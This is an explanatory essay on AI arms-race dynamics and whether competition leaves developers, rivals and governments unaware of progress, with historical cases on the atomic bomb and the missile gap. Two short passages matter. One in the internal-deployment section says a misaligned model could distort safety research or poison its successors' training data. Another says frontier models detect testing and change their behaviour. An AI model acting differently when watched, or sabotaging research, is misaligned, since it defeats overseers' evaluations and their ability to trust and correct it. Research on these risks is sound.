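# Arms-race dynamics in AI development, and whether racing leaves participants unaware of progress

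## What an AI race is, and how racing could hide progress

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states each try to reach a level of AI capability before the others. The developers are mostly companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and discussion of states centres on the United States and China. Since at least the 2010s, researchers have warned that such competition pushes participants to spend less time and effort on safety. A further argument is that racing leaves rivals with wrong ideas about each other and developers with wrong ideas about their own systems, and that the public and governments learn late what companies have built.

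### Companies, states and weapons

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, draw on economics to define a technological race between companies as one where the first to develop the technology earns the biggest reward. That reward may come from patents and secrets, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. But going first may not bring this reward, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and wait for regulation to settle, and some economists think late movers often do better. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their analysis to cases where going first brings at least a moderate advantage. They add that an AI race may have no finish line. Companies may instead try to stay ahead year after year, which still rewards speed when the gap between them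 is small.

States compete in AI for a mix of economic, security and status reasons, according to *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, the research group PEASEC's summary of its own 2025 article. The goal is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. But Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), do not share a single definition of AGI or of the race towards it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that such a race is under way.

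The two kinds of competition can merge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and technology companies. The companies generally began to race each other, then typically formed national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. This is weak evidence that real companies would do the same, because the designers built the game to resemble a race and the findings are its facilitators' recollections.

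The traditional definition of an arms race is narrower. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term to rival nations whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and up to 25. Military AI came nowhere near meeting this definition when Scharre wrote. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is now old, but Scharre also objects, independently of it, that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

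The distinction affects what competitors can know about each other's progress. In a contest over stockpiles, such as the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, each side can try to count the other's ships. In a race to build something first, there is nothing to count until somebody succeeds, so each side has to guess how close the other is.

### Why each competitor tests less

A safety margin is the time, testing and precaution that a developer keeps between what a system can do and what the developer has shown to be safe. Suppose companies A and B are close to releasing similar systems, and each can test its system for one month or six. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first. Higher numbers are better.

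| | B tests for six months | B tests for one month |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A tests for one month | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tests for six months, A gets 5 by hurrying and 4 by testing too. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 0 by testing. So A hurries whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and both get 2 although both would prefer 4. Their positions in the race are about the same as if both had tested, but their systems are riskier. This is a collective action problem because everyone would do better if everyone cooperated, yet each participant believes it is better off defecting. It becomes a race to the bottom when, over time, each competitor cuts precautions because the others do or may.

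Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B testing properly. Write *a* for A's payoff when both test properly, *b* when only A does, *c* when only B does, and *d* when neither does. Then it is rational for A to test properly if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the numbers in the table, this becomes 4*p* > 3*p* + 2, which no probability can satisfy. Now suppose customers punish a company that rushes when its rival does not, so *c* falls from 5 to 3. The condition becomes 4*p* > *p* + 2, and A will test for six months if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too.

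The outcome now depends on whether the companies trust each other. Two companies that would both rather test for six months will both hurry if each wrongly thinks the other will probably hurry. The remaining ways to make cooperation more attractive change the payoffs: raising the value of testing together, reducing the loss from being the only one to test, reducing the gain from being the only one to hurry, or making the outcome worse for both when both hurry.

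Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the maker. Real companies also meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because each can respond later to what the other did. A race to the top is also possible, in which competitors copy each other's good safety practices to win staff, customers and trust. Askell and colleagues left open whether AI development produces a collective action problem and how bad it would be, but they expected it to be worse when the leaders are close together.

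States have no regulator above them, so they can face what political scientists call the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described how groups that acquire power to escape the power of others make those others less secure, driving them to prepare for the worst. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, showed that this can trap even states that are content with the status quo, though less so when a state has enough "margin of time and error" to wait and see what its rivals do. That margin disappears if states believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, a view that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds in part of the literature.

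### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains a large neural network on huge quantities of text and other data, then trains it further by trial and error on harder and harder problems. Staff often begin using the model before this training is finished, which is called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as deployment within the company that develops the system. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to define it by the work the model does inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, so that a model with public users can also count.

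At the same time, the developer and sometimes outsiders evaluate the model, using structured tests of what it can do and how it behaves. Managers then decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, allows for risk assessment throughout this process, including during development and after deployment.

A developer in a hurry can save time or money at each point. During training it can cut back on monitoring, which at OpenAI adds 20 percent to computing overhead during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It can use a model internally before the evaluations are complete, let the model run for hours or days without human steering, or have experts review fewer of the changes the model makes to the code that trains the next one. Charnock and colleagues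 warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could distort safety research or poison its successors' training data. Before release, the developer can shorten outside testing. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, writes that such testing took days to weeks in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

The decision itself can also be opaque. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25 percent for its public account of its governance structure, because the account named the stages ("plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide") but gave too little detail about which bodies take part in them.

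### The argument about unawareness

A cut in testing is also a cut in knowledge, and this is where the further argument starts. It runs as follows:

1. Competition rewards speed more than it rewards measurement.
2. Rivals keep their results secret.
3. Capability changes faster than the tests and institutions that are supposed to track it.
4. Developers and governments therefore make decisions on false beliefs about what exists and how fast it is improving.

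Some officials openly favor speed. While ordering AI into a variety of military systems, US secretary of defense Pete Hegseth said that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment between humans and AI, Lawfare reports. But measuring AI progress takes time and computing power. Charnock and colleagues note that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of demanding research and programming tasks for AI agents, are difficult to run reliably.

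Sarah Kreps contrasts AI with nuclear forces, where a rival could look for missiles and deployments. Progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret, since even saying which model family an internal system belongs to could alert competitors to a new training run long before release.

The strongest models may be close to the maximum scores on those same two benchmarks, and when every new model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer show how much better the newest one is. Governments were also slow in the Intelligence Rising games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that states and the public will keep dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of AI development or invest in anticipating what comes next.

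People who know that they lack information can wait or hedge, so they need not form false beliefs. The argument therefore also needs the premise that competitors under pressure will guess, probably pessimistically. Kreps, following Jervis, says that states assume the worst when they cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one, and Brundage expects worst-case assumptions about adversaries' progress in AI too.

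There are two good objections to the argument that racing hides progress. The first is that racing also produces information. Companies that want customers publish benchmark scores with each release, and competitors spy on each other. In the Intelligence Rising games, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. The second is that AI is hard to measure with or without a race. Neural networks are difficult to interpret even for the people who build them, so some ignorance would remain if the world had only one developer. A case therefore supports the argument only if racing made the ignorance worse, for example by leading developers to cut tests or by giving someone a reason to conceal results.

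Competitors can also be ignorant of their rivals' progress, meaning that they don't know how far the others have come or are wrong about it. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so two states might go to war with both expecting to win. More statistics would not necessarily help. There are measures of spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and deployed military systems, but CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* finds so little agreement on which of them matter that someone who chooses among them carefully can support almost any story about who is ahead.

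A developer is ignorant of its own progress when it doesn't know, or is wrong about, what its systems can do or how fast its work is speeding up. A company that is overconfident about its system will spend too little on precautions without ever deciding to compromise on safety. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Schedule pressure during its development led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic phenomenon called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a rival, but a race could hide dangers in the same way, by leading developers to skip the tests that might reveal them. Even running every planned test may not fully show a developer what its AI system can do, because frontier models can often detect that they are being tested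 and sometimes change their behaviour.

Outsiders' ignorance is the gap between what developers have built and what the public, governments and outside experts know about it. This gap can be large even when the developer understands its own model well. The main harm is bad policy, since regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may regulate it too strictly or too leniently.

### Whether ignorance could calm a race

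Ignorance of a rival's progress can also reduce harm, because some true information is an information hazard, meaning that its spread increases expected harm. Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, concede that if a company announced it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. A developer that does not know a rival has just overtaken it has no new reason to shorten its tests, and in one formal model of an AI race, less information can mean less risk.

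Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that moving through it quickly could be safer if governments and peer companies can observe indicators such as benchmark performance and the scale of training. Brundage thinks the speed is dangerous in itself. Their volume's editors suggest that the dispute probably depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If the unawareness argument is right, competitive pressure does have this effect, and racing would undermine the openness that Kreps's case for speed depends on.

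Evidence on these claims comes from two twentieth-century weapons races, from formal models and an experiment, and from developments in AI in 2025 and 2026. For each case three questions matter:

1. Was there a race, or did one side only believe that there was?
2. What safety margin did the competitors give up?
3. Who was unaware of what, and did racing cause it?

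## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Within ten years, the United States overestimated Germany's atomic bomb programme and underestimated the Soviet Union's. During the Second World War, American scientists raced to build a bomb before Germany, which had decided not to build one. After the war, US intelligence analysts thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

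### The race with Germany

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. He now feared that Germany would use one in a bomb. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. In it the two men warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They asked for a supply of uranium, more money for experiments, and regular contact between the government and physicists.

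Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt asked for much less than a crash programme, and it did not produce one. Roosevelt's uranium committee began by spending $6,000. Large-scale work did not begin until after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme that October, and in mid-1942 the Americans moved from studying whether a bomb was possible to trying to build one. This effort became the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

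Fear of Germany peaked at the same time. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote on 22 June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. This was a fair assumption, since the two projects had achieved similar results up to that summer, according to the Deutsches Museum. It also suited Compton, who wanted his own work to go faster.

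In the same month, Werner Heisenberg, who led Germany's nuclear research, expressed scepticism about the bomb at a meeting with a military delegation, and Germany then dropped the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Gottstein writes that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, instead offered support for a small reactor project as a possible source of electric power. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarizes the historian Mark Walker's explanation that officials and scientists believed nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. Germany's ignorance of American progress therefore helped to keep it out of the race. The United States stayed in partly because it did not know about the German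 decision.

### When the Allies found out

Groves did not appoint a group to investigate German atomic work until late 1943, more than a year after the Americans had committed themselves to production. By the end of that year British intelligence, which had a well-placed spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow and there was no sign of industry on the scale a bomb would need. Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not accept this as final until someone had explained away both German scientists' early interest in the problem and the repeated reports that Germany had enough uranium.

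Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of intelligence officers and scientists who followed the invading Allied troops and seized German laboratories, papers and physicists. In late November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Goudsmit still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

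American leaders had begun to discount the danger well before Alsos reported. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling some of the same people that it *had been* in a serious race early on, but work on the bomb continued at full speed.

### Rotblat's departure, and why others stayed

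Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 article, he writes that his whole reason for being there was to prevent a Nazi victory. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says he came to doubt the German threat because of how much money and labor the project was absorbing. He could not believe Germany was doing the same thing more cheaply in the middle of a war. Then, in October 1944, James Chadwick, head of the British team, told him that according to intelligence the Germans were not working on a bomb.

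Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that its main claims were false, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anybody why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, officially because he was worried about his wife in Poland. This secrecy kept his colleagues from hearing the case for stopping from the one scientist who had acted on it.

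Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some who agreed with him feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Even earlier, Germany may not have been Groves's main reason for building the bomb. Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling the conversation forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. If his account is roughly right, better intelligence about Germany would not have changed Groves's mind.

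### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to study bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a fission bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the oceans fuse. Fusion releases energy, so if it heated the surrounding air faster than the energy escaped, the reaction would spread around the planet.

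The answer depends on whether fusion would add energy to very hot air faster than radiation would carry it away. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly and so rarely fuse, while electrons in such a hot gas radiate heavily. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found faults in Teller's assumptions and judged ignition extremely unlikely. In August 1946, after the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in a Los Alamos report. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

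Compton's recollection suggests that fear of Germany did not lower the standard of proof. In his 1956 memoir, he wrote that when Oppenheimer came to see him about the problem, they agreed that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. It would have been better, he wrote, to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The summer they met, Compton was also warning of German bombs in 1943, so he apparently set this limit when his fear of Germany was at its height.

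But he wrote this fourteen years later, and the novelist Pearl Buck gave a different version in 1959. After interviewing Compton, she reported that he would have stopped the project if the odds of catastrophe had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such probability, because the calculations ruled ignition out. The physicists seem to have answered the question before going ahead, but they gave up outside review, so a handful of people working in secret decided a matter that affected everyone alive.

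### The Soviet bomb

The Office of Reports and Estimates, at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its predecessor, was responsible for estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's forecasts, which became more precise and less accurate. The table adds the last one, from September 1949.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
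|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. Burr (2009), introducing the National Security Archive's documents on the test, notes that this was the American detection system's 112th alert and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes. On 20 September Vannevar Bush and other senior scientists wrote to the Air Force supporting its conclusion that a bomb had gone off.

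On that same day the Office of Reports and Estimates issued Intelligence Memorandum 225 (reproduced in CIA 1994), which gave mid-1950 as "the earliest possible date" for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable one. The memorandum attributed this estimate to the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Analysts were therefore still repeating the forecast more than three weeks after the test, although Steury dates its last appearance to 24 August. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days after the memorandum was issued. Burr explains that the office was so cut off from scientific intelligence that it did not know what other parts of the government had found.

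The analysts revised the memorandum in October. The revision, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), contrasts the explosion with the earlier estimate but mentions only mid-1950, the earliest possible date. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, likewise told a congressional committee that the estimate was off by "a few months". The explosion came about ten months before the earliest possible date and nearly four years before the date the analysts had called most probable.

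### How the analysts went wrong

The analysts' main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere, so the analysts concluded that Soviet progress had to be slow. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals.

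The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium of this purity can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and no non-nuclear use required so much of it. By one calculation, each month's shipment was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts found that the reserves they had estimated could not support such a programme, but they kept their estimate.

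Their evidence about reactors was also misleading. A reactor that makes plutonium for atomic bombs can use either heavy water or graphite to slow its neutrons. In July 1949 the State Department circulated the joint committee's latest estimate with an explanatory note. According to the note, the United States had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but had not heard even rumours of reactor-grade graphite, and if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, had told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The committee had not ruled graphite out, and in setting mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, it took account of signs that the Soviets had already finished a plant for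 extracting plutonium.

The same note shows that pessimism alone does not prevent an underestimate. The military planners who used these estimates wanted them to err on the side of safety, so the committee assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, but even its earliest date was too late.

Racing explains little of this. The office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but none focused on the Soviet bomb. It was busy with Berlin, the Italian elections and Soviet intentions in general. The analysts seem to have been too relaxed about their rival, unlike Compton, who had been too alarmed in 1942.

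### What the spies knew

The analysts also missed how much help the Soviet programme was getting from spies, who had been inside the Manhattan Project for years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on Soviet intelligence files, estimates that they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most important sources were two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The Soviets received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two different spies and copied it for their first test. Having two sources helped convince them that the design was not an American trick, which mattered to scientists who had reason to expect execution if the test failed. The Americans had published an outline of the project in August 1945, and the stolen documents filled in some of what it left out.

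The Soviets knew how the American bomb worked, but American analysts were unaware of this. In July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed, the CIA still thought the Soviet programme had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

The hurry to beat Germany, which had dropped out of the race, had made spying easier for the Soviet Union. The Americans did not yet treat the Soviets as competitors. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the war was too urgent for the project to be selective in hiring, and that its leaders cared more about avoiding congressional oversight than about preventing espionage.

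The Soviets also did not know that the United States could detect a distant nuclear test. They wanted to keep theirs secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up, and Truman's announcement of the test probably stunned them. In April 1950, partly in response to the Soviet bomb, the American policy paper NSC 68 called for massive military spending.

American estimates soon erred in the other direction. In June 1950 the CIA and other intelligence agencies tentatively estimated that the Soviet Union already had 10 to 20 bombs and would have 25 to 45 by mid-1951. But according to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

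### Was the race with Germany a mistake?

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that the United States was mistaken in thinking it was racing Germany to the atomic bomb. Belfield pairs the Manhattan Project with the missile gap, a similar American misjudgment in the late 1950s, as a warning to people who might one day support a crash programme to build AGI because they think a rival has one. In his view, the United States would not have made such a large effort, which took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, unless leading physicists had pressed for it and joined it. Because Germany had no crash programme to deter, the physicists' main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He speculates that if the bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

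Belfield gives three reasons for the German decision: the time needed to build a bomb, shortages of materials and labor, and Heisenberg's inability to guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. The last reason is the weakest because Belfield gives no source for it, the story seems to come from Speer's postwar memoirs, and Walker explains the decision without it.

The decision to build the bomb was reasonable given what people knew in 1942, and Belfield himself says that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". Suppose they put the chance of a German bomb at only one in ten, and thought that an American bomb would remove the danger. Building one then made sense if a Nazi monopoly would be more than ten times as bad as the early arrival of nuclear weapons. Many of them had fled fascism in Europe and would have readily believed that. One reader of the essay made a similar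 objection, adding that Belfield was judging with hindsight.

This defence gets weaker with every month after 1942. As the estimated chance of a German bomb fell towards zero, Germany stopped being a reason to continue, and continuing required another one. In reply to the objection, Belfield pointed out that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 or 1943, and that it did not stop the work when it arrived. Another reader suggested that this was because people who have invested heavily in a project are less willing to abandon it, even after its original purpose has gone. Rotblat's account of his colleagues fits this explanation, although their hopes of ending the war with Japan were a new purpose and not merely an excuse.

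The claim about a decade's delay is harder to defend. Belfield calls it plausible but does not cite a historian's estimate. The discovery of fission was public, and scientists in Britain began work on a bomb without waiting for the Americans. Rotblat started in Liverpool in 1939, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were working independently in Birmingham in 1940. They too were afraid of Germany, so their work does not show what would have happened without that fear. But rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union would have given both governments a new reason to build a bomb after 1945.

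The Soviet record is also inconclusive. Belfield says that the Soviets caught up within four years only because of immense espionage. Burr estimates that spying saved them a year or two, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly concludes that they could have built a bomb within a few years without it. These estimates all assume that the Americans built the bomb first. Otherwise, the Soviets would have had no design to steal. They would also have lacked proof that a bomb would work, which Steury calls an incalculable advantage. A delay of several years therefore seems likely without the Manhattan Project, but a full decade is a guess.

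Stopping in late 1944, when the evidence about Germany had become strong, would have gained much less time. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the bomb's fuel were already running, and Soviet spies were already at Los Alamos. Stopping then could still have changed what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August.

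## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, American estimates of Soviet weapons tended to be too high, most famously of missiles. From late 1957 many American officials, politicians and strategists believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The United States expected to have only a few dozen by then. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

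### How the belief arose

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020), American intelligence missed both breakthroughs.

A month after Sputnik, a panel studying how to protect Americans from nuclear attack sent President Eisenhower *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), better known as the Gaither Report. The country relied mainly on the threat of retaliation by the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, to which these bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". It advised raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The panel took its figures for Soviet strength from the intelligence agencies, so its warning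 was not independent evidence that those figures were right.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, records that two of the agency's leading missile analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June.

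### The forecasts

The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers American intelligence expected. The main estimate is the one the CIA's director supported. The Air Force often dissented from it.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | no separate figure | none | none |
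| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | | **91** | |

The forecasts fell slowly at first because the estimators meant to adjust them gradually, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Then the main estimate for 1961 fell by about three-quarters in three months.

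Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir, quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, he writes that the new estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, when the United States had about forty. But the September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. Later analysis established the figure of four for mid-1961. Ellsberg was right about the balance of forces, but he seems to have treated the estimate as more precise than it was.

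### How the error was made

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. American studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy the targets that analysts assumed it wanted to attack. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence kept the number and applied it to missiles. The forecast was thus an estimate of what the Soviets would need to carry out a plan the Americans had attributed to them.

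The first evidence against the missile gap was the small number of Soviet ICBM tests. By August 1958 American radar and other sensors had detected only six. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the true number was much higher. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 Soviet missiles within a year or two. A committee looked for undetected tests and found none.

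The CIA gave up the forecast only gradually. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts noted that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but still thought they might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Analysts explained this by pointing out that U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. But they also calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and Parkinson and Potter concede that they could not explain why there was no sign of such an effort.

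A rough calculation shows how much weight analysts should have given to the failure to find bases. Bases took about two years to build, and a typical one turned out to have eight launchers, so a Soviet force of 200 launchers by mid-1961 would have required about 25 bases under construction in spring 1960. If American planes had photographed a random tenth of the possible locations, the chance of missing all 25 would have been 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent. Analysts could not have been this confident, because the real flights did not follow random routes and they did not yet know how large a base would be. Even so, finding no bases was evidence for a small force. The estimators instead decided that they could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that there was no deployment.

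Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no figures because the evidence on deployment was so poor. They felt they had to provide them because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

Each military service's forecast suited its budget. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave high numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave low ones. Some SAC intelligence officers claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in January 1961, told the broadcaster WGBH that the Air Force had misinterpreted the data but had not meant to mislead anyone.

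Self-interest better explains the disagreement among the services than the overestimate. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet the forecast Dulles preferred in August 1960 was almost forty times too high for mid-1961. The Army and Navy came closest, with a forecast of about 50. Kaplan writes that few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the two services seriously, partly because of their obvious interest in a low number. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

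Secrecy then kept the error from being corrected. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and American secrecy kept doubts about the missile gap from the people most alarmed by it. From 1959 RAND received only the Air Force's estimates, or SAC's even higher ones. Its analysts checked their conclusions by assuming a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered cautious, without knowing that other agencies expected 50. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because an aide had traced the bomber error for him. But when Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic, told him in 1958 that the intelligence agencies were wrong, Eisenhower did not reveal the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

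### How satellites corrected it

U-2 flights could not settle the question. Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, after the Soviets protested and while he hoped for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included suspected bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the overflights ended.

That August the United States recovered the first film from Corona, its secret satellite programme. According to Bird and Bird, this one satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Correcting the estimates still took a year, because analysts could confirm a missile base from one photograph but needed wide coverage to show that there were hardly any. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. By September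 analysts had identified three bases for certain, all unfinished, and thought they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where bases were likely.

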